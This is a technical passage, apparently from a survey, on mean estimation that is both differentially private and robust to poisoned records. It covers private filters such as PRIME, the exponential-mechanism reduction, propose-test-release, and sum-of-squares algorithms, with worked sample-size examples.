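where b is the filter's error bound. The first inequality always holds. The second requires S and S′ to consist mostly of honest draws from a sub-Gaussian population with mean μ, and the two-cluster datasets do not. Dhar and Huang use an earlier removal rule than the one above, but the gap in the proof does not depend on the rule.

They also include in δ the probability that the error bound fails, which depends on the random draw of the honest records. But DP must hold for every fixed dataset, however unlikely, so δ can cover only the algorithm's own randomness.

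Their formula for b is

b = (3 + 2√η)κ + 2η√(C log(1/η)), with κ = (η + √2·η + √(2η))/(1 − 2η).

At η = 0.05 and C = 1, b is about 1.85 and does not shrink with n. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise has a standard deviation of about 20 per coordinate. In 100 dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about 200, whereas half-aligned records cause a shift of 0.35. The method therefore adds far too much noise for ordinary data but still too little for the worst case.

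In Dhar and Huang's experiments at a nominal ε of 1, their method had much smaller errors than a private Winsorized mean, which pulls extreme values in to chosen quantiles. The comparison is unfair because their method lacks the privacy guarantee that ε = 1 is supposed to express. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to a "mis-calculated sensitivity". They can repair it by first testing whether the data are well-behaved, but that test takes exponential time.

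### Keep the surviving records secret

Private versions of iterative algorithms usually add noise to the current state after each step. In gradient descent, for example, the state is a vector, and adding noise to it does little harm. But a filter's state is the set of surviving records, which changes too much for this approach to work when one record changes.

Liu and colleagues therefore never release that set. They release only noisy statistics of it:

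1. Spend 1 percent of the privacy budget on locating the data. A private histogram of each coordinate gives its fullest bin, and these bins fix the centre of a box with side B = 8√log(dn/ζ), where ζ is an allowed failure probability. Clip every record to the box.
2. Count the survivors and add noise. If the noisy count is below 3n/4, refuse to answer.
3. Compute a noisy mean μ_t and a noisy value of the greatest variance. If the variance is low enough, publish μ_t and stop.
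4. Otherwise, add Gaussian noise to the covariance matrix and take the top direction v_t of the result.
5. Draw Z_t. Score the records with μ_t and v_t, and from the top 2ηn remove those that score at least dB²Z_t. Return to step 2.

The last step replaces τ_max with dB², the scale of the largest possible score inside the box. Because dB² is the same for every dataset, no single record can raise the threshold for the others.

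The privacy proof rests on the paper's Lemma 2.2. Let the distance between two datasets be the number of records found in one but not the other, taking the larger count if the two differ. Neighbouring datasets are at distance 1. Now filter datasets X and X′ for t rounds with the same parameters (μ_ℓ, v_ℓ, Z_ℓ) in each round ℓ, and call the survivors S_t(X) and S_t(X′). Then

distance(S_t(X), S_t(X′)) ≤ distance(X, X′).

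Neighbouring datasets thus remain neighbours, or become identical, however many rounds follow.

We only need to check one round. Suppose X and X′ share every record except one, which is a in X and a′ in X′. With μ and v fixed, a record's score depends only on the record itself, so shared records have the same scores in both datasets. If a and a′ are both in the top group, or both outside it, the filter treats every shared record the same way in X and X′.

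In the remaining case, only one of them, say a′, is in the top group, where it displaces one shared record b in X′. If a′ scores too low for removal, so does b, and the filter keeps b in both datasets. If the filter removes a′, it may also remove b from X, while b remains in X′. The remaining records of X then include a but not b, and those of X′ include b but not a, so the two sets still differ in just one record.

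Ties need a fixed rule, so that shared records keep the same order in both datasets. Liu and colleagues break them by comparing coordinates.

The lemma also explains why they remove records outright. In the weighted filter in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), each round multiplies every record's weight by 1 − τ/τ_max, so one extreme record changes τ_max and therefore every other record's weight.

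Each statistic in steps 2 to 4 now needs only as much noise as it would without filtering. The parameters from earlier rounds have already been released privately, so the analysis can treat them as fixed. With the parameters fixed, two neighbouring datasets are still neighbours after filtering. On the two-cluster data, the noise hides which side has the extra record.

### Why this filter needs d² records

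The private filter needs on the order of d rounds in the worst case, both because the false records may be spread over many directions and because the fixed threshold slows it down. With n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and ζ = 0.1, B is about 36 and dB² is about 130,000. The filter then removes a half-aligned record with a score of 45 only if Z falls below 45/130,000, which happens about once in 3,000 rounds.

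The rounds share one privacy budget. For T rounds, advanced composition (the rule for adding up many small privacy losses) allows each release an ε₁ of order ε/√T. The covariance matrix is the most demanding release. Ignoring B and logarithms, its noise distorts the variance in the worst direction by about d^(3/2)/(nε₁). The filter has to detect excess variance of order η, so it needs

n ≥ d^(3/2)/(ηε₁) ≈ d^(3/2)·√T/(ηε),

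which is d²/(ηε) for T = d. The full requirement in the paper is of order d/η² + d²·log(1/δ)^(3/2)/(ηε), again with logarithmic factors omitted.

### How PRIME reduces the number of rounds

PRIME improves on this filter by changing both the scores and the threshold. Its score covers all directions at once:

τ = (x − μ)ᵀU(x − μ), with U = exp(aE)/tr(exp(aE)).

E is the sum, over the rounds so far, of the noisy covariance matrix minus the identity, and a is a positive step size. The matrix U divides a total weight of 1 among the directions, and a direction's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated excess variance. This technique is called matrix multiplicative weights.

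Suppose d = 400 and there are five groups of half-aligned records, each with 1 percent of the data and its own direction. Suppose also that aE has reached 6 along those five directions and is 0 elsewhere. Each of these directions then has a weight of about 0.17, and together they have 84 percent of the total. A false record in any group scores about 34, while honest records average 1, so a single threshold can filter all five groups. A filter that used only the top direction would find one group at a time. If all 400 directions had equal weight, false records would score the same as honest ones, because their lengths are similar.

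PRIME sets the threshold using a private histogram of the scores, with bins that double in width. It picks the largest power of two, ρ, such that the scores above ρ exceed it by a combined amount of at least 31 percent of the total excess score (the sum of τ − 1 over all records). The filter then removes records in the top group that score at least ρZ. In the 100-dimensional example, once the weight has settled on v, ρ is 16 instead of 130,000. One round then removes all the false records and, on average, about 19,000 honest ones. Liu and colleagues prove that such a round cuts the total excess score by about a quarter and removes, on average, at least twice as many false records as honest ones.

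PRIME groups the rounds into epochs. Both the number of epochs and the number of rounds in each are of order log d, so the total is of order (log d)². With

n ≈ d/η² + d^(3/2)·log(1/δ)/(ηε)

records, up to logarithmic factors, the error is of order η√log(1/η) with probability 0.9. This holds for η below some constant that is itself less than 0.1. The running time is of order d³ + nd².

| Filter | Rounds, up to logarithms | Records at d = 100 | Records at d = 1,600 |
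|---|---|---|---|
| Not private | up to d | 40,000 | 640,000 |
| Private, one direction per round | d | 10 million | 2.6 billion |
| PRIME | (log d)² | 320,000 | 18 million |

The table sets η = 0.05, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ and drops constants and logarithmic factors, so its figures are useful only for comparing the methods. Extrapolating from the experiments in the previous section suggests that PRIME would need about ten million records at d = 100, about 30 times the table's figure. The constants in the proofs are larger still. The proof for PRIME's heavy-tailed version needs thousands of rounds per epoch, though in the experiments PRIME stopped after at most three epochs.

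Reducing PRIME's failure probability to β multiplies the sample size it needs by about log(1/β). By the group privacy test, PRIME's privacy guarantee would therefore not make it robust on its own, and its robustness comes from the filtering.

### The price of finding a direction privately

Private mean estimation without corruption has a privacy term of d/(ηε) records, and PRIME still needs √d times that many. The extra factor comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance.

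A record of length √d contributes a d × d matrix with Frobenius norm d to the covariance sum, so changing one record can change the covariance by about d/n. The Gaussian mechanism adds noise of about d/(nε) to each of the d² entries. This noise changes the variance in the worst direction by about 2√d times the noise in one entry, which is on the order of d^(3/2)/(nε).

The size of the box makes this worse. In the 100-dimensional example with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise in each entry is about 0.7, even if the analyst uses the whole privacy budget on one covariance matrix. In the worst direction the noise reaches about 14, while the attack raises the variance by only 2.3. Clipping to a ball of radius 12 around an accurate private centre would reduce the worst-direction noise to about 0.02. The analyst should therefore refine the centre and shrink the clipping region before searching for directions.

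A better algorithm for releasing the covariance matrix would not remove the d^(3/2). Narayanan (2023), in *Better and Simpler Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, proves that any (ε, δ)-DP estimate of a normal distribution's covariance, accurate to within λ in every direction, needs about

d/λ² + d^(3/2)/(λε)

records when δ is small. Robustness without privacy needs only d/λ², if computing time is unlimited. The proof measures how strongly the estimate correlates with each record. DP limits the correlation with any one record, while an accurate estimate must have a large total correlation with all of them, so there must be many records.

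Finding only the top direction still requires about d^(3/2) records for arbitrary data, but *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (2021) shows that about d are enough for independent sub-Gaussian draws. *DP-PCA* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2022) nearly matches that sample size with an efficient algorithm that goes through the data once in small batches. *An Iterative Algorithm for Differentially Private k-PCA with Adaptive Noise* (Düngler and Sanyal, 2025) extends it from one direction to any number k. A filter cannot simply use these methods, because their accuracy guarantees assume independent draws and an adversary has chosen some of the filter's data.

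When Liu and colleagues published PRIME, they did not know whether an efficient, robust and private mean estimator could avoid the factor of √d. Hopkins and colleagues later showed that one can for normally distributed data, using sum-of-squares programs instead of a filter.

### Data with heavy tails

Liu and colleagues give a version called PRIME-HT for honest data whose variance is at most 1 in every direction. With about d^(3/2)·log(1/δ)/(ηε) records, its error is of order √η, which is the best possible.

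Honest records can now lie much farther out, so PRIME-HT clips records to a ball with a radius of order √(d/η), which is about 45 at d = 100 and η = 0.05. The larger ball multiplies the noise in the covariance by 1/η. But the filter can stop as soon as the largest variance falls below a constant, so it tolerates 1/η times as much noise. The two changes cancel, so the sample size has the same form as before.

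The analyst can make failure less likely by splitting the records at random into several groups, running PRIME-HT on each, and combining the results with a robust average. Each person's record affects only one group, so the repeated runs use no more of the privacy budget than a single run, but every group must be large enough for PRIME-HT to work.

### Signs that the filter has failed

PRIME does not run on very small datasets, but this check protects only privacy. With ten epochs, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, PRIME runs on any dataset of more than about 2,700 records, far fewer than an accurate result requires.

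With too few records, the noise can make PRIME stop early. Under the same settings, with a million records in 100 dimensions, the noise in the first variance check has a scale of about 11. The half-aligned attack adds 2.3 to the variance, and PRIME stops if the excess variance plus noise is below 0.15. It therefore has about a 41 percent chance of stopping before it removes any records. The analyst would then receive the poisoned mean, with a noise vector of length 1.7 added, without any warning.

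Filtering is worthwhile only if the noise in the variance check is well below η log(1/η) and the noise in the published mean is below the target error. Both noise levels depend only on n, d, ε, δ, B and the number of epochs, so calculating them uses none of the privacy budget.

PRIME returns no answer if its filter has removed more than about a quarter of the n records. It needs this rule because one record has more influence on the mean when fewer records remain. If a fraction η of the records is false, a filter that removes n/4 records must remove at least (1/4 − η)n honest ones. The expected number of honest records removed is at most ηn, so by Markov's inequality the probability that PRIME returns no answer is at most η/(1/4 − η). This bound is 4 percent at η = 0.01 and 25 percent at η = 0.05.

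These are upper limits, and they assume that the analyst has enough data and has not underestimated η. An attacker who controls more than a quarter of the records might force a refusal by making those records easy to detect. If the analyst then publishes an ordinary private mean, that estimate has no defense against the poisoned records. A second filtering run avoids this but uses more of the privacy budget. Before running the filter, the analyst should therefore decide how to respond to a refusal and set aside the privacy budget for that response.

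### Later private filters

Brown, Hopkins and Smith (2023), in *Fast, Sample-Efficient, Affine-Invariant Private Mean and Covariance Estimation for Subgaussian Distributions*, keep outlier removal stable in another way. They measure each record's length relative to the covariance of the records they keep. For each of a series of gradually looser length limits, a greedy algorithm finds the largest set of records that satisfies the limit. These sets are nested, and averaging over about 1/ε of them produces weights that change little when one record changes. The algorithm then runs a private test and returns no estimate if more than about 1/ε records look like outliers. If the data pass, it publishes the weighted mean plus noise whose covariance is proportional to the weighted covariance.

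The method needs a number of records proportional to d, not d^(3/2), because it never releases an accurate covariance matrix. Its privacy proof makes no assumptions about the data, but Brown and colleagues designed it for honest sub-Gaussian data, and it does not stop collusion. In the 100-dimensional example, the half-aligned records raise the variance along v to 3.3. This reduces their squared length relative to the covariance to about 65, compared with about 100 for honest records, so they pass the test and shift the mean by 0.35. Obvious outliers fail the test, so an attacker could make the method refuse to answer with on the order of 1/ε records, however large the dataset.

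*A Fast Algorithm for Adaptive Private Mean Estimation* (2023) takes a similar approach. Its covariance step removes unusual pairs of records and returns no estimate if it has to remove too many.

In distributed machine learning, each participant can instead add noise to its own contribution before sending it. A filter applied afterwards uses only privatized data, so it causes no further privacy loss, whatever its sensitivity. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) uses a weighted filter that requires an upper bound f on the number of corrupt inputs but no bound on the variance of the honest ones. The filter keeps reducing weights until their total falls below n − 2f, then returns the weighted mean from the round in which the greatest variance in any direction was smallest.

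*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) studies such filters on noisy gradients. The total variance of each participant's noise grows with the dimension d, but the variance in any single direction does not, so a filter that tests single directions still works in high dimensions. However, when participants add the noise themselves, the noise in the mean is √n times as large as when a trusted analyst adds it once, for the same ε and δ per record. With a million participants, it is 1,000 times as large.

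## Select the mean by counting the records that would have to change

A filter decides which records to drop and averages the rest. A private estimator can instead give every possible value of the mean a penalty that depends on the data, then draw one value at random, favouring low penalties. Here, the penalty is the number of records that someone would have to change before a robust estimator returned that value. The draw is then private on every dataset and keeps the robust estimator's resistance to collusion, without the extra factor of √d in the sample size that PRIME needs, but it is difficult to compute.

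### The exponential mechanism

Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced the exponential mechanism in 2007. Let s(X, t) be the penalty of candidate t on dataset X, and suppose that changing one record changes any candidate's penalty by at most Δ. The mechanism draws t with probability proportional to

exp(−ε · s(X, t)/(2Δ)).

The probability of selecting a candidate is its weight divided by the total weight of all candidates. Changing one record changes each weight, and therefore the total, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so the selection satisfies pure DP.

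The noise with density exp(−‖z‖/s) in the section on colluding records comes from this mechanism when the penalty is the distance from the clipped average. Colluding records shift that average, so the points with low penalties shift too. The mechanism is private for any penalty, but its robustness depends on which penalty is used.

### The median as an example

The median of 1,001 records of a single measurement is the 501st in order. If a candidate t lies between the 530th and the 531st, someone would have to move 30 of the 530 records below t to make it the median, one onto t itself and the rest above. The penalty of t is therefore 30. Changing one record changes any such count by at most one, so Δ = 1.

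Hopkins and colleagues use the weight exp(−ε · penalty), which gives 2ε-DP. With ε = 1, a candidate that needs 30 changes has a weight of e^(−30), or about 10⁻¹³, relative to the median. Asi and colleagues divide the exponent by 2, which gives ε-DP, a guarantee twice as strong, and the same candidate then has a relative weight of e^(−15). The examples below use the first form.

Sampling from this distribution is easy. All candidates in the gap between two neighbouring records have the same penalty, so the gap's total weight is its length times e^(−ε · penalty). The analyst sorts the records, picks a gap with probability proportional to its weight, and publishes a uniformly random point in it. If the data are standard normal, there are about 400 records per unit near the centre, and the published value typically lies within about 0.0025 of the median, which is much smaller than the median's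 sampling error of about 0.04.

If an adversary falsifies 50 records, each one changes any penalty by at most 1, so together they change it by at most 50. The draw almost always has a penalty below 7 on the poisoned data, so its penalty on the honest data is almost always below 57. For a standard normal population, a candidate 57 places from the median is about 0.14 away from it. This limit holds however far out the false records are, because the penalty only counts records.

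The analyst must still restrict the candidates to a range from −R to R, where R in this section bounds the length of the true mean and is no longer a clipping radius. A candidate above all the records has a penalty of 501 and a weight of e^(−501), but without this restriction there would be infinitely many such candidates, and their total weight would be infinite. The range can be very wide, because even at R = 10²⁰⁰ the far candidates together have a negligible share of the weight. Clipping to such a range would have required noise proportional to R.

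### From any robust estimator to a private one

The same count works for any robust estimator in any dimension. Call the estimator θ̂, and let d(X, X′) be the number of records in which two datasets of equal size differ. The penalty of a candidate θ is

score_X(θ) = min { d(X, X′) : ‖θ̂(X′) − θ‖ ≤ r₀ }.

This is the smallest number of records that would have to change for θ̂ to return an estimate within r₀ of θ. Because of the tolerance r₀, the best candidates fill a ball of positive volume, so a random draw can land on one of them.

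The privacy proof only has to show that changing one record changes the score by at most 1. This holds because any X′ that lies k changes from X lies at most k + 1 changes from any neighbour of X. The proof requires only that θ̂ be deterministic, and Hopkins and colleagues note that an analyst with unlimited computing time can make any randomised estimator deterministic while losing a constant factor in accuracy.

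Selecting the mean this way avoids the obstacle that private filters had to work around. In the earlier two-cluster example, moving a single record made the filter's answer jump from +100 to −100. The counting penalty gives candidates near +100 a score of 0 and those near −100 a score of 1, so their weights are 1 and e^(−ε). The weights swap on the neighbouring dataset. Either answer is reasonably likely on both datasets, so the output hardly reveals which side has the extra record.

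Hopkins and colleagues found this reduction independently of Asi and colleagues. The penalty is older, and Asi and colleagues trace it to 2013 work on genomic data and to Hilal Asi and John Duchi's later "inverse sensitivity mechanism". The two papers added the proof that robustness of θ̂ is enough to make the private draw accurate.

### The volume argument

Selecting the mean this way guarantees privacy but not accuracy. Bad candidates individually have small weights, but in high dimensions they vastly outnumber good ones. Doubling the radius of a ball in 100 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At ε = 1, a penalty of about 69 would only offset that increase in volume.

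Lemma 2.1 of Hopkins and colleagues states when the weights win. Let r(η) be the error of the robust estimator when a fraction η of the records is corrupt. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − β over the honest sample, this error bound holds for every η and every way of corrupting that fraction. Choose a level η₀ and set the tolerance r₀ to r(η₀). Then the draw lies within 2r(η₀) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2β, provided that for every η between η₀ and 1

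n ≥ [ d · log(2r(η)/r(η₀)) + log(1/β) + O(log(ηn)) ] / (ηε).

The proof compares two volumes.

1. Suppose θ has a score of ηn, with η at least η₀. Some dataset X′ that differs from X in ηn records makes the estimator return a point within r(η₀) of θ. Because the estimator is robust, that point is within r(η) of the true mean. So θ itself is within 2r(η) of the true mean.
2. Every candidate within r(η₀) of θ̂(X) has a score of 0 and a weight of 1. The total weight is therefore at least the volume of a ball of radius r(η₀).
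3. The candidates with a score of ηn all lie in a ball of radius 2r(η), and each has a weight of e^(−εηn). Their share of the total is at most

(2r(η)/r(η₀))^d · e^(−εηn).

4. This share is below β once εηn exceeds d · log(2r(η)/r(η₀)) + log(1/β). Adding up the shares for all scores from η₀n to n contributes the small term log(ηn).

So, with probability at least 1 − 2β, the draw has a score of at most η₀n and therefore, by the first step, an error of at most 2r(η₀).

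The better the estimator withstands corruption, the smaller the ball in step 3 and the fewer records privacy requires. Asi and colleagues use a simpler version of the argument that treats all bad candidates alike, as points somewhere in the ball of radius R. In return they get an explicit count. The robust estimator must withstand

2 · [d · ln(R/r₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)] / ε

changed records, and the private error is then at most four times the robust one. For d = 100, R = 100, r₀ = 0.01, β = 0.001 and ε = 1, that is about 1,900 records, or 0.19 percent of a million.

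### The mean of normal data

For normal data with identity covariance, an estimator such as the Tukey median has an error r(η) of order α + η for any η below one half, when n is well above d/α². No estimator can guarantee accuracy when η is above one half, but the analyst can restrict the estimate to within R of the origin, so r(η) is at most of order R.

Set η₀ = α. Two values of η decide the sample size. Near η = α, the ratio of radii is a constant, and the lemma requires n of order (d + log(1/β))/(αε). At η = 1 the ratio is about R/α, and the lemma requires d · log(R)/ε, plus a term in log(1/α) that is smaller than the first requirement. Together with the records that the robust estimator needs, the total is of order

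d/α² + (d + log(1/β))/(αε) + d · log(R)/ε.

If we ignore constants and set d = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, the three terms are about 10,000, 1,000 and 700. Privacy therefore adds less than a fifth to the number of records needed for ordinary sampling. In the simpler argument of Asi and colleagues, d/(αε) is multiplied by log(R/α) instead of having a separate term added to it, so privacy requires about 9,200 records in the same example. If the analyst knows only that the covariance is bounded, a robust error of α permits an η₀ of order α², and the privacy term grows to d/(α²ε).

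No pure-DP estimator can avoid the term with R. Roughly (R/α)^d disjoint balls of radius α fit in the region where the mean may lie. For each ball, there is a dataset on which an accurate estimator returns a point in that ball with probability at least 1/2. Changing at most n records turns any dataset into any other, so pure DP implies that on one fixed dataset the estimator returns a point in each ball with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so n must be at least about d · log(R/α)/ε.

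The constants in the proofs are much worse than these examples suggest. Asi and colleagues' error bound for the normal mean has a leading constant of at least 168. For a million records in 100 dimensions, this puts the bound above 1, where their result no longer applies.

### What happens when the input is poisoned

Suppose ηn records in the analyst's dataset are false. A candidate that scores k on this dataset scores at most k + ηn on the clean one. If the drawn candidate scores at most η₀n on the poisoned dataset, then by the first step of the proof above, its error is at most 2r(η + η₀). The volume argument still holds with slightly larger balls. The private estimate's error therefore depends on η in the same way as the robust estimator's, and it does not grow with d.

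In the 100-dimensional running example, the 50,000 half-aligned records shift the plain average by 0.35 along their common direction v. Suppose the robust estimator returns the average if no direction has a variance above 1, and otherwise returns nothing. The poisoned data has a variance of 3.3 along v, so the estimator returns nothing until some records change. Replacing the false records lowers the variance enough with the fewest changes, and it also brings the average back to the true mean. The true mean therefore has a score of about 50,000.

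A dataset with an average of 0.35 along v and a variance of only 1 takes many more changes to reach. The way to reach it with the fewest changes is to replace all the false records and the 66,000 or so genuine ones that lie lowest along v, putting every replacement about 1.9 units above the true mean. The poisoned average therefore has a score of about 116,000. At ε = 1 its weight is e^(−66,000) times that of the true mean, and any difference in volume in 100 dimensions is far too small to offset this.

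Counting does not protect against an attack that the robust estimator misses. The tail swap described earlier leaves the variance at 1 and moves the average by 0.22, so the wrong answer scores 0 on that dataset.

### Refusing to answer instead of bounding the mean

An analyst who has no idea where the mean lies can relax pure DP to approximate DP and exclude all candidates whose score exceeds a limit. The remaining candidates fill a bounded region, so the analyst no longer needs R.

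The cutoff creates a new privacy problem. A candidate just inside the limit on one dataset may be just outside it on a neighbouring one, where its probability drops to zero. The δ in the guarantee allows for this if the candidates near the limit have a total probability below δ. That holds when the data are well behaved, but some datasets leave a huge volume of candidates near the limit and hardly any below it. The estimator has to detect such datasets and return no estimate, and the decision whether to return one must itself be private.

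Hopkins and colleagues let the robust estimator refuse to answer when a dataset does not fit its assumptions. They also require that, for every dataset X the estimator accepts, even an atypical one, any change to fewer than η*n records leads it either to refuse or to return something close to its answer on X. The private algorithm computes T, the lowest score of any candidate. It always answers if T is below 0.1η*n and always refuses if T is above 0.2η*n. Between these thresholds, the probability of answering falls gradually enough as T rises to satisfy DP. This replaces d · log(R)/ε in the sample size with log(1/δ)/ε.

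Asi and colleagues call a dataset bad if a limited number of changes could move the robust estimate by more than a set bound. Their algorithm counts how many records would have to change to make the dataset bad, adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, and returns an estimate only if the noisy count exceeds 2 · ln(1/min(δ, β))/ε. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, that threshold is about 28 records. The robust estimator must withstand 8 · (d + ln(1/min(δ, β)))/ε changed records, which is about 910 in 100 dimensions with the same parameters. This requirement does not depend on R.

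A refusal rule also lets an attacker block the release. In the polynomial-time version described below, Hopkins and colleagues use slightly different limits, so refusal becomes possible at T = 0.3η*n and certain at T = 0.7η*n. They suggest 0.01 as a small enough value of η*. With that value, an attacker could force a refusal by making 0.7 percent of the records conspicuously false, and the accuracy proof covers corruption only up to η*/10, or 0.1 percent. A more careful analysis might improve these proof constants, but an analyst who expects 5 percent corruption cannot rely on the theorem as it stands.

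### Two earlier designs based on resilience

Before these reductions, two exponential-time estimators combined privacy with robustness at close to the best sample size. Both rely on resilience, which is close to the stability condition introduced earlier. A dataset is resilient if deleting any fraction γ of its records changes the mean in every direction by at most a small ρ, in units of the spread in that direction, and changes the variance by a similarly small amount. For a large normal sample, ρ is about 0.11 at γ = 0.05. In the two-cluster dataset, deleting 5 percent from one side moves the mean by more than 5 units.

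Resilience limits sensitivity as well as what an adversary can achieve. If deleting any fraction γ of the records moves the mean by at most ρ, then any group containing a fraction γ of the records has an average within about 2ρ/γ of the mean. The group with the largest values must therefore include at least one value no more than that distance above the mean, and the group with the smallest values must include at least one no more than that distance below it. After trimming both groups, all the remaining values lie within about 2ρ/γ of the mean, so changing one record moves their average by an amount of order ρ/(γn).

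The exponential-time estimator that Liu and colleagues published alongside PRIME first checks that no small subset of the data moves the mean much, and refuses if the check fails. It uses resilience both to find the robust mean and to bound that mean's sensitivity. For sub-Gaussian data it reaches an error of order η√log(1/η) with about

d/η² + (d + √d · log(1/δ))/(ηε)

records, up to logarithmic factors, and needs no bound on the true mean. When δ is not too small, this matches the known lower bound for private estimation without any corruption. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited computing time, an analyst pays nothing extra in records for having robustness as well as privacy. A version for bounded covariance reaches an error of order √η.

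Xiyang Liu, Weihao Kong and Sewoong Oh then built a more general method in *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions*. They start from propose-test-release, a scheme of Dwork and Lei's. The analyst proposes a bound on the sensitivity that holds for ordinary data, tests privately whether the actual data are far from any dataset that violates it, and releases a noisy answer only if the test succeeds. Dwork and Lei's scheme works well for single numbers. The high-dimensional version has these steps:

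1. For every direction v, project the records onto v, trim a small fraction at each end, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the rest.
2. Give each candidate a penalty equal to its largest distance from the trimmed mean in any direction, in units of the trimmed standard deviation.
3. Propose a sensitivity Δ of order ρ/(γn) for this penalty and a maximum penalty of order ρ.
4. Find the smallest number of changes that would lead to a dataset on which the final step would violate DP. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, and refuse if the result is below (2/ε) · ln(2/δ).
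5. Draw from the exponential mechanism, restricted to candidates below the maximum penalty.

Trimming each direction separately removes the factor of √d. In 100 dimensions, an honest record can move an ordinary average by about 10/n. But the record is extreme only in directions close to its own, where trimming removes it. In nearly all other directions, its component is about 1. If the penalty were instead the distance to a single robust estimate of the whole vector, the method would need about d^(3/2)/(αε) records, as PRIME does.

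This penalty measures distance, whereas the reduction counts records. The penalty's sensitivity is small only on resilient data, so the method needs the test in step 4. But the method adapts to an unknown covariance. It bounds the error relative to the spread in each direction using a number of records proportional to d, which is too few to estimate the covariance matrix itself.

The method also tolerates false records, up to a fraction set by the trimming. It trims twice the corrupted fraction at each end and requires the honest data to be resilient at 5.5 times that fraction. The proof assumes that γ is at most 0.015, so it covers corruption of up to 0.27 percent. It bounds the error by 32ρ. Liu, Kong and Oh did not try to optimise these constants. They also did not aim for a usable algorithm, since step 2 searches through all directions and step 4 searches through neighbouring datasets.

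### Making the count computable

The counting reduction has the same problem. Scoring one candidate means searching through every dataset that differs from the real one in a few records. With 1,000 records, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 of them to replace, before deciding what to replace them with. Even if all the scores were known, drawing a candidate from a region in 100 dimensions would not be simple.

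Hopkins and colleagues overcome both obstacles for normal data with the sum-of-squares (SoS) method. They first write the search as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. For each record x_i, an unknown w_i states whether to keep it (1) or replace it (0), and an unknown vector x′_i stands for the record in the altered dataset. The conditions are:

- w_i² = w_i, so that w_i is 0 or 1;
- the sum of the w_i is at least n − T, so that at most T records change;
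- w_i · x′_i = w_i · x_i, so that kept records stay as they are;
- the covariance matrix of the x′_i is at most slightly above 1 in every direction.

The score of a candidate is the smallest T for which the system has a solution whose average lies near the candidate. The system's last condition makes the estimate robust, because a dataset that shares most of its records with an honest sample and has no excess variance must have nearly the right average.

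Solving such a system exactly can take exponential time. The SoS method instead looks for a table of numbers, one for each product of up to six of the unknowns. The table must behave like a list of averages over a random solution in two respects. Every squared polynomial of low degree must have a non-negative average, and the conditions above must hold when multiplied by such squares. Such a table can exist even if the system has no solution. Finding the table is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time.

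The relaxation preserves accuracy because the robustness proof, which shows that the altered average must be close to the true mean, uses only low-degree polynomials and the fact that squares are non-negative. Every step of such a proof also holds for the table, so any average that the table yields is also close to the true mean.

The relaxation's table must satisfy the limit on the number of changed records as a strict condition, not just on average. Otherwise it could describe a mixture that usually keeps all the records but occasionally replaces every one with points as far away as R allows. The average number of changes would be small, but the mean of the data could move by an amount that grows with R.

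The strict limit complicates the sampling because the score is no longer convex. It is still quasi-convex, meaning that for every t, the candidates with a score of at most t form a convex set, whose volume we call V_t. The algorithm picks a level t with probability proportional to e^(−εt) · (1 − e^(−ε)) · V_t, then draws a uniformly random point from that level's set. A candidate with a score of s belongs to every set from level s upwards, so its total density across those levels is proportional to e^(−εs), as the exponential mechanism requires. Random walks can estimate the volumes and draw the points in polynomial time.

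A computer finds the scores only approximately, and pure DP rules out any output, however unlikely, that a neighbouring dataset could not produce. Hopkins and colleagues therefore shift the levels by a random amount so that rounding errors rarely matter. They also round the output to a fine grid, where they can control the probability of every point to within a factor of e^(O(ε)).

### The guarantee and why it needs a known covariance

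Theorem 1.5 of Hopkins and colleagues covers sub-Gaussian data whose covariance is the identity and whose mean has a length of at most R. An adversary may corrupt a fraction η of the records, up to some fixed constant. A polynomial-time algorithm that satisfies pure DP then estimates the mean with an error of at most α plus a term of order η, up to logarithms, with probability at least 1 − β, if n is of order

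(d + log(1/β))/α² + (d + log(1/β))/(αε) + d · log(R)/ε.

This matches the sample size of the exponential-time reduction up to logarithmic factors. The failure probability can be as small as e^(−d) without more samples. In a companion theorem for approximate DP, log(1/δ)/ε replaces the last term, and R affects only the running time.

The algorithm needs the covariance because it detects colluding records by the excess variance they cause. If it is given only an upper bound of 1 on the variance, false records can go undetected in any direction where the honest records' variance is lower and, as shown earlier, shift the mean by an amount of order √η. The smaller error is still possible in principle for sub-Gaussian data, but a polynomial-time algorithm that achieved it would also improve on the best efficient non-private robust estimators, which researchers have tried hard to do.

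If the covariance is known but is not the identity, the analyst can rescale the data first. Assuming the wrong covariance, however, causes problems. If the true variance is 1.5 in a single direction and the analyst assumes 1, about 6.5 percent of the honest records would have to change before the data looked consistent with that assumption. The version with a refusal option would then probably refuse, even with no adversary.

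When the covariance of normal data is unknown, Hopkins and colleagues estimate it privately too, still in polynomial time. The leading term of the sample size then rises from d/α² to d²/α². Ignoring constants, that is an increase from 40,000 records to 16 million at d = 400 and α = 0.1.

### Where the reduction asks for too many records

The volume argument assumes that an adversary who changes ηn records could push the robust estimate anywhere in a ball of radius r(η). Sometimes the adversary can reach only a much smaller region, and the lemma then overstates how much privacy reduces accuracy.

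Suppose the analyst wants every coordinate of a normal mean to be within α, and does not care about the combined Euclidean error. The "ball" for this measure of error is a cube. Lemma 2.1 gives a sample size of order

log(d)/α² + d/(αε) + d · log(R)/ε.

An adversary with a fraction η of the records can move the mean by about η in Euclidean distance. That is enough to move one coordinate by η, but moving all of them by η would take a Euclidean shift of η√d. So the estimate can reach only a small part of the cube. By measuring that part directly, Hopkins and colleagues replace the middle term with

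d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε),

up to logarithms. At d = 400, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, this lowers it from 4,000 to about 740. The term with R stays, and at R = 100 it is about 1,800, so the total falls by less than the middle term does.

### Polynomial time need not mean practical

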